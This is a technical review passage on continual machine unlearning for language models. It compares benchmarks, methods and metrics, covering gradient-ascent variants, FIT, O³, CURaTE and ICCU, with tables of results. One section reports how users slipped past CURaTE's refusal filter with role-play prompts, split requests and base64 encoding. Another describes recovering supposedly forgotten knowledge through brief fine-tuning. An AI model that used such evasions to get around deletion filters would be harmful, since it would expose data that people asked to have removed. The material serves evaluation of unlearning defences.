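These are the results on the news articles after a single request. Lee and colleagues ran the methods that used news as retain data, and Klochkov ran those that used OpenWebText. (The first four columns of scores are on a scale where the target and retain models, from Lee and colleagues, show the starting point and the goal.)

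| Method | Retain data | Verbatim | Knowledge | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retain model | | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| GA+KL | News | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
| GA+KL | OpenWebText | 0.0 | 51.2 | 91.9 | 50.7 |
| NPO+KL | News | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
| NPO+KL | OpenWebText | 0.0 | 51.1 | 89.0 | 50.1 |
| Mean teacher | OpenWebText | 8.4 | 40.0 | −6.9 | 50.8 |

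With OpenWebText, GA+KL and NPO+KL kept about five points more utility, although they removed the articles' wording completely. In the sequential test, the mean teacher and NPO+KL preserved utility well over the four batches.

NPO+KL's success is the more informative of the two because Lee and colleagues had included the same method in their series. So neither repetition nor the total of 3.3 million tokens has to ruin a model, and a good part of the decline in MUSE probably came from a retain set that was too small and narrow. Yuan and colleagues' results with refusal training on TOFU support this explanation, since adding general text to the retain set prevented most of the late decline. The comparison with Lee and colleagues isn't perfectly clean, though, because Klochkov also gave the forget loss only a twentieth of the weight of the retain term and stopped NPO+KL after two passes on the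 single request, while Lee and colleagues made ten.

MUSE measures utility with questions about the retained news articles, and the mean teacher maintained its utility score while losing other knowledge. After one request, its accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU had fallen from 40% to 31%. When Klochkov trained for longer, until the model had no more knowledge of the forgotten articles than the retain model, MMLU accuracy fell to 19.5%, which is below chance, while MUSE's utility score was still 51.3. A test of four requests that reports only this score could miss most of the damage.

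### PCH: three hundred requests

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, extended the series to 300 requests. Their benchmark, PCH, has 600 items written by GPT-4o, 200 each of personal, copyright and harmful content. The personal items are records of invented people. Invented research papers and code stand in for copyrighted work. The harmful items include rumours and conspiracy theories but contain no dangerous instructions. Each item comes with a question, such as which street Liam Hawthorne lives on.

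Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on all 600 items and then deleted them one at a time, testing after every sixtieth request. By the end, half the data had moved from the retain set to the forget set. Training a retain model for every stage would be impractical, so they interpolated to estimate the standards for the intermediate stages. This makes the absolute scores a little uncertain but affects every method equally.

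They score forgetting by how closely the unlearned model's answers match the retain model's. Let $F$ be the geometric mean of three measures on the forget set: answer probability, ROUGE-L and the share of tokens predicted correctly. Let $FQ$ be the same quantity for the retain model. Forget degree is

$$\text{FD} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \left|\frac{F}{FQ} - 1\right|\right).$$

Retain utility uses the same formula on the retain set. Some made-up values show how forget degree behaves:

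| Model | Probability | ROUGE | Accuracy | $F$ | $F/FQ$ | Forget degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain model | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Successful unlearning | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| No forgetting | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 2.47 | 0.00 |
| Collapsed model | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A model that has stopped producing output, with a ROUGE score of 0, gets exactly 0. Maini and colleagues warned that TOFU's forget quality could let the same model pass. If the model gives a true sentence a normalised probability of 0.00010 and the false ones an average of 0.00009, the truth ratio is 0.9, which is normal for a retain model. Forget degree uses the probabilities themselves, so a collapse is obvious.

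The formula doesn't show the direction of the error. A forget degree of 0.5 can mean that the model's score on the forget set is half the retain model's or one and a half times it. The formula also gives low scores to methods that don't aim to reproduce the retain model's guesses. A model that declines every question about Liam Hawthorne would have a very low ROUGE score, and therefore a forget degree near zero, even if it answered everything else perfectly.

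### Llama 3 after 60 and 300 requests

Xu and colleagues compared their method, FIT, with several others on Llama-3-8B. One of these, ALKN (adaptive localization of knowledge negation), was designed for continual unlearning. It adapts task vectors, which Wu and colleagues also tested, to limit how far the parameters drift. GSM8K, in the last column, is a set of school-level maths problems.

| Method | FD, 60 requests | Retain utility, 60 | FD, 300 requests | Retain utility, 300 | MMLU, 300 | GSM8K, 300 |
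|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0 | 58.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| GA+GD | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 62.2 | 47.1 |
| NPO | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 58.4 | 50.8 |
| NPO+KL | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 61.2 | 53.0 |
| ALKN | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 62.2 | 57.1 |
| FIT | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 65.6 | 57.0 |

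Gradient ascent ruined the model within the first 60 requests, and it never recovered. At the end of the series, FIT had the best forget degree, retain utility and MMLU score, and about the same GSM8K score as ALKN. O³, which leaves the original weights in place, had been slightly ahead of FIT after 60 requests. FIT's forget degree fell from 0.90 to 0.75 between 60 and 120 requests and then hardly changed.

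GA+GD unexpectedly seems to forget better as requests accumulate. Its forget degree at the five checkpoints was 0.01, 0.06, 0.17, 0.46 and 0.55, and retain utility rose alongside it. Most likely, the first sixty requests broke the model and the retain term then gradually repaired it. With every request, GA+GD also trains on correct answers to the remaining questions, and a model that relearns how to answer those will give more plausible answers to the forgotten ones too. The rise in forget degree therefore probably reflects a return to normal language rather than more forgetting. A measure that simply rewards low scores on the forget set would have rated the broken model at 60 requests above the partly repaired one at 300.

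NPO caused a different kind of damage, mostly to items related to the deleted ones. After 300 requests, the model had lost nearly all its ability to answer questions about the PCH items it should have kept, yet it still scored 58% on MMLU and 51% on GSM8K. A developer who checked only general benchmarks would have seen a modest decline and missed this loss.

These rankings depend heavily on the model. After 60 requests on Llama-2-7b-chat, GA+GD had a forget degree of 0.86 and a retain utility of 0.87, whereas it had collapsed on Llama 3. NPO+KL also did better on Llama-2-7b-chat, scoring 0.89 and 0.82, and FIT scored 0.94 and 0.98. Xu and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method and model, which may have suited some combinations much better than others, so the collapse of GA+GD on Llama 3 isn't strong evidence that the method can't handle long series.

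### Three proposed causes of collapse

Xu and colleagues attribute collapse to overlapping requests, unstable steps and parameter drift, and FIT has a remedy for each. (The resetting of NPO's reference model, which explained its failure on the TOFU series, isn't on their list.)

Requests overlap because different facts are often stated in the same ordinary words. If a model gets a hundred requests to delete an address, each one also lowers the probability of "lives at", although nobody asked the model to forget that phrase. If each request cut it by 5%, less than 1% of the original probability would be left. FIT splits each new request into chunks and compares them with the text of earlier requests. It unlearns any chunk that is sufficiently different. It discards a similar chunk only if leaving it out doesn't noticeably change the model's loss on the request. This check is meant to stop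 FIT from discarding "My name is Bob" just because an earlier request contained "My name is Alice".

The filter reduces privacy because the developer has to keep the text from earlier deletion requests, or at least numerical representations of it, to compare with new requests. In Belieni and colleagues' setting, the developer can't keep the text.

Xu and colleagues argue that unlearning steps become unstable when a developer applies one method to every request, because the updates push the parameters in similar directions and a strength that suits one request may be too much for another. FIT chooses a method for each request by measuring how sensitive the loss on that request is to small changes in the input. When sensitivity is low, it trains the model on random labels, which is an aggressive method. It uses NPO when sensitivity is moderate and NPO+KL, the gentlest of the three, when it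 is high.

Parameter drift is the gradual movement of the whole network away from its original state. To limit it, FIT switches off each layer in turn, measures how much the loss on the request changes, and updates only the quarter of the layers with the largest effect (eight of 32 in Llama-3-8B). Xu and colleagues don't want to update far fewer layers, because knowledge in the untouched layers could later resurface.

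They tested the three remedies by removing one at a time:

| Version of FIT | FD, 60 requests | Retain utility, 60 | FD, 300 requests | Retain utility, 300 | GSM8K, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 57.0 |
| Without the choice of method | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 14.1 |
| Without the filter | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 55.7 |
| Without the choice of layers | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 55.0 |

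Each part of FIT helps, but only the choice of method seems to prevent a gradual collapse. Without it, FIT did fairly well for 60 requests but had lost almost all of its performance after 180. Removing the filter or the choice of layers did most of its damage before the first checkpoint. Without the filter, forget degree was practically the same after 300 requests as after 60, which one would not expect if overlap between requests were steadily degrading the model.

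Despite the result for the choice of method, a developer may not have to keep switching. NPO+KL alone, without the filter or the restriction to certain layers, reached 0.59 and 0.60 after 300 requests, far above FIT with a fixed method. So a sufficiently gentle method can handle the series without switching, and the fixed version of FIT may have failed because its one method was too aggressive.

The other two remedies also make unlearning gentler in general, because the filter leaves less text to unlearn and the choice of layers leaves fewer parameters to change. To show that overlap and drift matter in the way Xu and colleagues describe, one would want to compare FIT with a version that discards the same number of chunks at random and another that updates a random quarter of the layers. If those versions did as well as FIT, the benefit would come from unlearning less text and changing fewer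 parameters, regardless of which ones.

### ICU-Bench: do earlier deletions last?

A method can pass the test for each request when it arrives, but data removed for earlier requests can still become recoverable later. *ICU-Bench* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) checks for this over 100 requests, using models that read images as well as text. The benchmark has 1,000 invented people, half with a medical report and half with an employment contract. Each request removes seven people, for a total of 700. After every batch of ten requests, the benchmark also tests the model on 180 people it should remember.

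They fine-tuned the models on images of the complete documents. If the test used the same images, a model could read a diagnosis off the page, so a correct answer wouldn't show that it remembered the diagnosis. They therefore also ask questions about images with the relevant field masked, and some questions with no image. Nearly all the questions are multiple-choice.

Forgetting rebound is the measure of whether old deletions fail. Let $A_b$ be the model's accuracy, on masked images, for everyone deleted in earlier requests, as measured at the end of batch $b$. Then

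$$\text{FR}_b = \max(0,\; A_b - A_{b-1}),$$

and the reported score is the average over the series. If accuracy goes from 30% to 25%, 31% and 29%, the only rise is six points, and the average of the three steps is 2. The retain stability rate is the average change in accuracy on the people the model should remember, counting rises and falls alike. Low values are better for both.

Both measures can mislead when taken alone. A model that forgets everything in the first batch and never recovers has stable accuracy from then on. Forgetting rebound can mislead because the group of deleted people grows. Suppose the model answers 20% of the questions about the first seventy people and 40% of those about the next seventy. Adding the second group raises the average from 20% to 30%, which counts as a rebound of ten points even though the model has recovered nothing about the first seventy.

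Wang and colleagues compensate for this by also following each batch separately through the rest of the series. Accuracy on the first request sometimes fell and then rose again, including with MMUnlearner, a method designed for models that handle images, so some of the rebound is real. They also have another language model rate the fluency of the answers from 0 to 2, to detect models that have stopped producing readable text.

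| Method | Rebound, 50 requests | Rebound, 100 | Stability rate, 50 | Stability rate, 100 | Fluency on forgotten people, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA+GD | 0.51 | 0.28 | 9.23 | 6.46 | 0.90 |
| MANU | | 0.34 | 11.42 | 5.12 | 0.45 |
| MMUnlearner | 1.95 | 5.45 | 2.62 | 6.82 | 1.80 |

MANU removes knowledge by suppressing neurons associated with the forget set. Its rebound was low and its stability improved, but with a fluency of 0.45, much of its output was barely readable. MMUnlearner still wrote fluently after 100 requests, but its rebound had nearly tripled since the fiftieth request. Plain gradient ascent and NPO have no usable scores because the models became unstable or collapsed.

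The table gives accuracy after 100 requests, as percentages. The forgotten people are those in the latest batch, and the last column comes from a general test of questions about images.

| Model | Method | Forgotten people | Remembered people | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 89.1 | 88.1 | 76.8 |
| | GA+GD | 25.3 | 45.5 | 44.7 |
| | MANU | 21.8 | 25.2 | 10.3 |
| | MMUnlearner | 33.3 | 42.7 | 68.0 |
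| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 65.8 | 67.2 | 69.3 |
| | GA+GD | 34.2 | 41.2 | 63.6 |
| | MANU | 24.2 | 23.8 | 15.8 |
| | MMUnlearner | 32.5 | 57.3 | 12.1 |

None of these models both forgot selectively and stayed useful. MMUnlearner came closest on LLaVA when judged only on the invented people, with a 25-point gap between those it should forget and those it should remember. But the model's accuracy on general questions fell from 69% to 12%. On Qwen, the same method preserved most of the model's general ability but halved its accuracy on the people it should have remembered.

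The results over the series also suggest that much of the apparent forgetting was accumulated damage. On Qwen, the first request with GA+GD reduced accuracy on the deleted people only from 91% to 88%. By the fiftieth request, accuracy on the batch being deleted was 15%, although every request used the same number of passes. Accuracy on the people the model was meant to remember had also fallen, to 48%. Earlier requests had probably weakened the model's knowledge of people not yet selected for deletion, rather than the method becoming better at deletion.

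### Recovering what the model lost

All these benchmarks test a model right after unlearning, but if the developer releases the weights, other people can train the model further. Klochkov tried this after a single request on MUSE by fine-tuning a mean-teacher model on general instructions unrelated to the news. The score for knowledge of the forgotten articles rose from 40 to 58, close to the original 64, and MMLU recovered from 33% to 41%. The instructions are very unlikely to have contained the articles' facts, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

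Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) studied this more systematically in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, which has the same lead author as the work on PCH. They unlearned text in one request or in a long series, then briefly retrained the model on the forget set itself, similar text from the retain set, or unrelated text, using no more text than the forget set contains. They classified forgetting by whether this retraining could reverse it and by whether the damage was confined to the forget set or affected everything.

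After a single request, forgetting was mostly reversible. The methods lowered accuracy on the forget set and did limited harm elsewhere, but a little retraining brought most of the lost accuracy back. The models' internal representations had also changed very little. (Retraining on the forget set is the weakest form of this evidence, because it teaches the facts again. A fair test would compare the speed of recovery with that of a retain model, as Dorna and colleagues did on TOFU.)

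A long series of unlearning requests had one of two outcomes. With moderate settings, performance often dropped sharply on both the forget set and the retain set but returned after retraining, so a model that seemed to have collapsed could still contain the knowledge it was supposed to lose. With high learning rates and many requests, the loss was permanent on both sets. Accuracy looked equally poor in both cases, but Xu and colleagues could tell them apart before any retraining by measuring how far the model's internal representations had moved.

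They found one apparent exception, a version of GA+GD that changes only the most influential parameters. With it, the model permanently lost the forget set and kept most of the rest. But in that experiment they retrained the model only on retained or unrelated text. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance.

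## Continual unlearning with the original weights left in place

Some methods for continual unlearning leave the trained model's weights unchanged, so the model can't lose any abilities, however many deletion requests arrive. Instead, the system checks each question as it comes in, and refuses or changes its answer if the question concerns deleted material. Otherwise the original model answers as before. The hard part is recognising which questions concern deleted material.

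### O³: an adapter that switches on for some questions

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, put the unlearning into a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original ones. Where a layer would normally multiply its input $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, their method, O³, computes

$$h' = Wh + w(x)\,ABh.$$

The thin matrices $A$ and $B$ make up the adapter, and $w(x)$ is a number that depends on the question $x$. When $w(x) = 0$, the original model answers, and when $w(x) = 1$, the adapter has its full effect. The adapter has 20 million parameters, compared with 6.8 billion in the Llama 2 model it modifies.

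For each request, the developer trains the adapter to refuse the questions in the forget set, or to pick random options if they are multiple-choice. No retain set is necessary. All requests share one adapter, so deleting Bob's data could interfere with the deletion of Alice's. Gao and colleagues try to prevent this by adding a penalty to the loss for request $t$:

$$0.1\,\big\|A_{t-1}^\top A_t\big\|^2.$$

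The penalty is zero when the columns of the new $A$ are at right angles to those of the old one. It isn't obvious why this should protect Alice's deletion, since the system uses only the latest adapter. The deletion may hold simply because an adapter trained to refuse will refuse almost any question that activates it. On a data set of requests to a digital assistant, removing the penalty barely affected forgetting but reduced accuracy on the material to be kept from 97% to 22%.

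The number $w(x)$ comes from detectors, one for each request. A detector is a small language model that turns a question into vectors. It measures how far the question is from the forget set as a whole and from the most similar single question in it. The developer calibrates the detector on the forget set, keeping a fifth of the questions out of its training to see how it scores questions it hasn't met. O³ runs every detector on each incoming question and uses the largest weight. (As printed, the formula for the weight never goes below 0.5, which would leave the adapter half on for every question. The code presumably differs, because scores on general knowledge hardly changed.)

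The main TOFU test makes three requests, using the standard forget sets of two, ten and twenty authors. These sets are nested, so each request repeats the authors from the one before, and the test can't show whether an earlier deletion lasts. A second test avoids this by splitting the ten-author set into five requests of two authors each. Gao and colleagues count an answer as correct if it is closer in meaning to the true answer than to any of TOFU's wrong ones. With five wrong answers for each question, guessing would score about 17%. The table gives the percentages after the last request. SOPO is refusal training with a more elaborate optimiser, and it also used a retain set.

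| Requests | Method | Forgotten authors | Other invented authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Target model | 85.3 | 85.8 | 86.3 |
| Three | SOPO | 34.5 | 80.2 | 84.2 |
| Three | O³ | 15.5 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| Five | SOPO | 54.2 | 75.2 | 76.5 |
| Five | O³ | 17.0 | 85.2 | 86.0 |

### CURaTE: comparing each question with stored requests

*CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026) works without an adapter, by storing a vector for every question in the forget set and refusing any new question that is too similar to one of them.

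This requires a model that can tell a rewording from a lookalike. Before release, the developer takes 6,000 ordinary questions and has a language model write a paraphrase of each, a similar-looking question with a different answer, and a lookalike of the paraphrase. The developer then trains a small embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors, on the resulting 18,000 pairs. If $d$ is the cosine distance between the two vectors in a pair (one minus their cosine similarity), the loss is

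$$\tfrac{1}{2}d^2 \;\text{ for a paraphrase,}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\;0.5-d)^2 \;\text{ for a lookalike.}$$

Training therefore pulls paraphrases together and pushes lookalikes apart to a distance of 0.5. When Bae and colleagues replaced the lookalikes with unrelated questions, only 58% of the system's refusals were justified, compared with 90% for the full method.

After release, the developer only has to embed the forget questions and store the vectors. This took 0.04 seconds for a batch of requests, whereas methods that trained the model or an adapter took three to five and a half minutes. When a user asks a question, the system finds its highest cosine similarity to any stored vector. If the similarity reaches a threshold $\delta$, the user gets one of 229 stock refusals; otherwise, the question goes to the model.

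On TOFU, Bae and colleagues deleted twenty authors in three stages of ten, five and five. They reworded the forget questions for the test, because an exact copy of a stored question would always match. These are the ROUGE scores for Llama 2 after the last stage:

| Method | Forgotten authors, reworded | Other invented authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
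| Refusal training | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| NPO | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| O³ | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| CURaTE | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

A longer test used RETURN, a set of questions about real people, and deleted facts about three people at each of ten stages. With a small Qwen model, CURaTE reduced ROUGE on the deleted facts from 0.61 to 0.09 and left it unchanged at 0.61 for people who had not requested deletion. Gradient ascent and NPO had destroyed the same model by then. With CURaTE, ROUGE also fell on other facts about the people who had requested deletion, from 0.61 to 0.58 on one set of questions and from 0.58 to 0.56 on another. One would expect a similarity filter to have trouble with such closely related facts.

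Bae and colleagues also wrote borderline questions, which should resemble a deleted question but have a different answer. The ones for TOFU and RETURN are too easy to be very informative, because the instructions for writing them ruled out all names. For example, the counterpart to "How many films did Ingmar Bergman direct?" is "How many colors are in a standard rainbow?" The borderline questions for TruthfulQA, a test built on common misconceptions, are harder. For example, a question about which EU countries produce a lot of wine is paired with a deleted question about which have big oil reserves. CURaTE scored 0.59 on these harder questions and the original model scored 0.70, so the filter evidently refused a fair number of harmless questions.

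O³ did worse in these tests than in Gao and colleagues' own. In their three-request test, the Llama 2 model kept 99% of its score on the remaining invented authors. It kept about 91% in *ICCU*'s experiments and only 10% in Bae and colleagues'. The differences in scoring are too small to explain this. O³ preserved other knowledge well when Bae and colleagues tested it on school science questions, using a model that O³'s developers had released. Its settings may not have suited the TOFU model they used.

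On the science questions, O³ had to forget biology, physics, chemistry and economics in turn. Its accuracy on the original forget questions was between 5% and 21% across the four stages, but it forgot much less when Bae and colleagues reworded them. Gao and colleagues had tested their detector only against small changes to the characters in a question, which it withstood.

### What a threshold lets through and what it refuses

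Suppose a CURaTE filter has stored one question, "What genre does Carmen Montenegro write in?" Five users ask the questions below. The similarities are made up for illustration, and an asterisk marks a mistake.

| Question | Correct response | Similarity | $\delta = 0.9$ | $\delta = 0.8$ | $\delta = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which genre is Carmen Montenegro known for? | Refuse | 0.94 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
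| What sort of thing does Montenegro write? | Refuse | 0.78 | Answers* | Answers* | Refuses |
| Which historical novelist's father was an optometrist? | Refuse | 0.52 | Answers* | Answers* | Answers* |
| What genre does Jordan Sinclair write in? | Answer | 0.84 | Answers | Refuses* | Refuses* |
| What genre is *War and Peace*? | Answer | 0.72 | Answers | Answers | Refuses* |

At a threshold of 0.8, the filter wrongly answers two questions about Montenegro and wrongly refuses one about Sinclair, another TOFU author. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 blocks the casually worded question about Montenegro, but also the one about Tolstoy. Raising it to 0.9 lets the question about Sinclair through, but the filter still answers the same two about Montenegro. No threshold gets all five right, because the question about Sinclair is closer to the stored one than two of the questions about Montenegro are.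 Only a better embedding model or more stored questions would help.

On average across Bae and colleagues' four benchmarks, the filter refused 93% of the questions it should have, and 90% of its refusals were justified. The 90% would probably be much lower in practice, because few users ask about deleted people. If one question in 1,000 were about a deleted person, and the filter wrongly refused only 0.5% of the rest, then out of 100,000 questions it would correctly refuse 93 and wrongly refuse about 500.

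Users can also try to get around the filter. On RETURN, with a threshold of 0.8, the filter caught 78% of questions that told the model to play a role but only 41% of those that split the request into pieces. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 raised these rates to 96% and just over 65%. Encoding the question in base64, which turns text into seemingly random characters, made the filter far less effective because the embedding model no longer received a recognisable sentence.

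Wrong refusals can also accumulate. The filter uses a question's highest similarity to any stored question, which can rise but never fall as more questions are stored. If the threshold stays fixed, the filter will keep refusing any harmless question it refuses now, unless someone withdraws a request. Wrong refusals increased only slightly over ten stages, but Bae and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the thousands or millions of requests that a deployed system might receive.

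### ICCU: requests turned into written rules

ICCU replaces the stored questions with short rules describing what to refuse. It groups the forget set into clusters of similar questions and has a language model write one rule for each cluster. It then keeps only the rules and the centre of each cluster. The developer can discard the questions, which is an advantage over CURaTE, which keeps a vector for every question. But a rule that singles out one author presumably has to name her, so the rules could become a readable list of people who have asked to be forgotten.

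A new question goes through two checks. The first measures its distance from the nearest cluster centre, and if the distance is above a threshold, the model answers normally. Otherwise, ICCU retrieves the three nearest rules and asks a language model whether the question matches any of them. This second check can be a separate step, or the rules can go into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the question. In the system-prompt version, the model judges whether a rule matches and, in the same reply, answers the question as if there were no rules. If the verdict is yes, the software replaces the answer with "I don't know." The model may therefore write out the deleted fact every time, but the user sees only the replacement. If the software can't read the verdict, it shows the model's answer.

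For each request, *ICCU* finds the distance that would include 95% of that request's own forget questions. It sets the threshold to the largest of these distances over all requests so far. Neither this maximum nor the collection of rules depends on the order of the requests. The requests aren't completely independent, though, because one that covers widely scattered questions can raise the threshold for all of them. The rule check then has to decide more questions.

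The main TOFU test uses the same three nested requests as the O³ test. After the last request, with Llama 3, the separate filter refused 92.5% of questions about the twenty deleted authors and 0.6% of those about the other 180. A longer test deleted 100 authors in twenty requests of five. The refusal rate for each group of five authors changed by no more than two percentage points as later requests followed, and ended between 93% and 100%. Wrong refusals of questions about the remaining 100 authors rose from 2% to 5%.

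Rewording the questions made little difference in the three-request test. The filter refused 94% of reworded questions about deleted authors and 1.4% of those about remembered authors. It also worked on questions translated into Russian (94.5% and 4.9%). In Chinese, it still refused 91% of questions about deleted authors, but also 28% of those about remembered authors.

The second check, a set of rules, is meant to let through harmless questions that fall near a cluster. On TOFU it did more harm than good. With the distance check alone, the filter refused 97.3% of the 400 questions about deleted authors and 0.9% of the 3,600 others. Adding the rules let through about 11 more harmless questions, but also 19 more about deleted authors. The tradeoff was better on hazardous knowledge, where the rules prevented refusals on roughly 270 of the 14,000 MMLU exam questions and let through about 70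 more hazardous ones. Even there, a developer might reasonably prefer the extra refusals.

### Does filtering count as unlearning?

None of these systems removes anything from the original model. Xu and colleagues, who developed FIT, object that an adapter like O³'s leaves the information in the base weights, where it could become active again. They add that any mistake by the detector weakens the forgetting. On their own PCH benchmark, though, O³ was slightly ahead of FIT after 60 requests. Yuan and colleagues object on privacy grounds to keeping the original model as a reference for NPO. Their objection seems at least as strong when the developer keeps using that model to answer questions.

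This could matter legally, because the EDPB's standard for an anonymous model covers direct extraction as well as queries, and a filter reduces only the risk from queries. If the developer releases the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter.

Bae and colleagues respond by widening the definition of unlearning. They distinguish "parametric" unlearning, which changes the weights, from "behavioral" unlearning, which only has to stop the system from giving out the flagged information. *ICCU* acknowledges that the knowledge remains but calls this a deliberate trade-off, and points out that methods that change the weights often just suppress knowledge too. The relearning experiments in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* support that last point. Still, recovering knowledge from a model that was fine-tuned to forget it takes more training, whereas switching off a filter takes none. *ICCU*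 lists as an advantage that a developer can reverse a deletion by removing its rules, which is possible only because the model never lost the information.

In defense of their approach, Gao and colleagues argue that when a company keeps its model private, customers can't tell which version it is running, regardless of whether it has changed the weights or added a detector. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that each answer came from the promised system, and they would work equally well for either method. This is a fair point about verification, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the company still holds the data.

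Filters make the most sense as a first response. CURaTE can act on a request almost immediately and leaves answers to most other questions unchanged, while fine-tuning takes longer and can do lasting damage. The developer could then leave the deleted data out when training the next version of the model. Bae and colleagues similarly suggest that periodic retraining could handle very large numbers of requests.

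The choice of metric can also decide the dispute in advance. Bae and colleagues consider probability-based scores such as the truth ratio meaningless for CURaTE, because it doesn't change the model's probabilities. On TOFU's 10% task, CURaTE would get the same forget quality as the target model before unlearning, about $10^{-19}$, even if it refused every question about the deleted authors. That score would accurately reflect what the weights contain but badly misrepresent what users can learn from the system. O³ is a partial exception, because its adapter does change the probabilities when it is active. Gao and colleagues report a test based on the truth ratio, in which O³ scored 0.87 after three requests and SOPO 0.77. Probability-based measures of utility have the opposite fault, because they would give a perfect score to a filter that refused every question.

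## Forgetting real people: the Llama 3 test and RWKU

Llama 3 learned about the Italian film director Dario Argento from pretraining documents that outsiders can't identify. So anyone testing whether a method can remove such knowledge has to build their own forget set.

### Twenty people Llama 3 knew well

Yuan and colleagues chose 20 people, including Argento, and wrote 20 questions about each. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct the 400 questions and used its answers as the forget set. They also chose 40 other people as neighbours. Questions about 20 of them went into the retain term, and questions about the other 20 measured utility after unlearning. This test is stricter than TOFU, which uses the same retain set for training and measurement, because a method has to preserve answers about people who were left out of the unlearning training.

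Each question also has a short reference answer. When asked about Argento's nationality, Llama 3 replied that he is an Italian director, screenwriter and producer, and added his date and place of birth. The reference answer is "Dario Argento is Italian." Yuan and colleagues used the same questions in training and testing, but they trained on the long answers and scored the models against the short ones, so a method couldn't do well just by making the model's own wording unlikely. For the older methods, they tried three learning rates and two training lengths and reported the best results, so a failure is less likely to be due to a badly chosen setting.

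In the table below, utility is the harmonic mean of the six measures on the 20 neighbours kept out of training. The counts of correct answers come from the entailment score, which checks whether the reference answer follows from what the model wrote. TriviaQA is a general-knowledge test with short answers.

| Method | Utility | Forget efficacy | Correct on neighbours (of 400) | Correct on forget set (of 400) | TriviaQA |
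|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 251 | 276 | 0.51 |
| GA+GD | 0.24 | 0.90 | 193 | 1 | 0.07 |
| NPO+GD | 0.21 | 0.68 | 51 | 29 | 0.00 |
| IDK+GD | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| ME+GD | 0.49 | 0.93 | 196 | 1 | 0.49 |
| IDK+AP | 0.53 | 0.82 | 175 | 6 | 0.34 |

Only ME+GD and IDK+AP kept most of the model's utility. ME+GD makes predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible, while IDK+AP teaches the model to refuse but keeps answers about the neighbours more likely than refusals. Even so, ME+GD lost 22% of the model's correct answers about the neighbours, who were not targets for forgetting, and IDK+AP lost 30%.

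GA+GD did about as well as ME+GD by the same count, with 193 correct answers against 196. Its utility was only half as high mainly because it gave the reference answers an average token probability of 0.06, compared with 0.21 for ME+GD. GA+GD did more damage to the model's maths than to these answers. It cut accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 27%, whereas ME+GD kept it at 70%.

NPO+GD had nearly the same effect on both groups of people. ROUGE was 0.54 on the neighbours and 0.51 on the forget set, but few answers were correct for either group. The model still wrote the right sort of sentence, but with wrong facts.

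Some of the lost utility may have nothing to do with forgetting. Yuan and colleagues repeated the experiment with low-rank adapters instead of full fine-tuning, and included a run labelled "GD", presumably the retain term with no forget loss. Utility fell from 0.61 to 0.48 in that run and to 0.46 with ME+GD, also using an adapter, so most of ME+GD's loss appears even when the model isn't unlearning anything. Perhaps training on a few hundred questions about 20 people changes how the model phrases its answers, which would affect several of the six utility measures.

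### Refusals that spread to the neighbours

After IDK+GD (refusal training with the ordinary retain loss), the model answered no questions about the neighbours correctly. ROUGE on these questions fell from 0.78 to 0.0015, but the average token probability of the correct answers rose slightly, from 0.34 to 0.36. As on TOFU, the model still had the facts but refused to give them. Utility is zero because one of its six components, the entailment score, is zero.

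A model can stop giving an answer even though the average probability of the answer's tokens barely changes. This is because it writes one token at a time, and the first token largely determines whether the reply will be a refusal. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.35, and refusal training makes nearly every reply begin with "I", which lowers the probability of the answer's first token to 0.001. Once that first token is in place, the other nine still have a probability of 0.35 each. The arithmetic mean therefore falls only from 0.35 to 0.32, although the model will almost never produce the answer.

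The retain loss discourages such refusals for the 20 people it covers. But the model can satisfy it by learning to answer questions about those 20 and refuse questions about everyone else, and the utility test covers other people. IDK+AP directly lowers the probability of a refusal, which also protected against refusals for people outside the 20.

Most of the methods lowered scores on TriviaQA more than on any other general test. Yuan and colleagues suspect this is because its short questions and answers closely resemble the forget set. The results for IDK+GD fit that explanation, with accuracy halving on TriviaQA but falling only from 64% to 62% on MMLU and from 76% to 75% on GSM8K.

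The format of the tests probably contributes too. MMLU and two of the other general tests are multiple-choice, so a tester can score them from the probabilities the model gives each option, and a model that refuses every question in writing could still do well. TriviaQA and GSM8K require written answers, but GSM8K's maths problems don't look much like questions about a film director.

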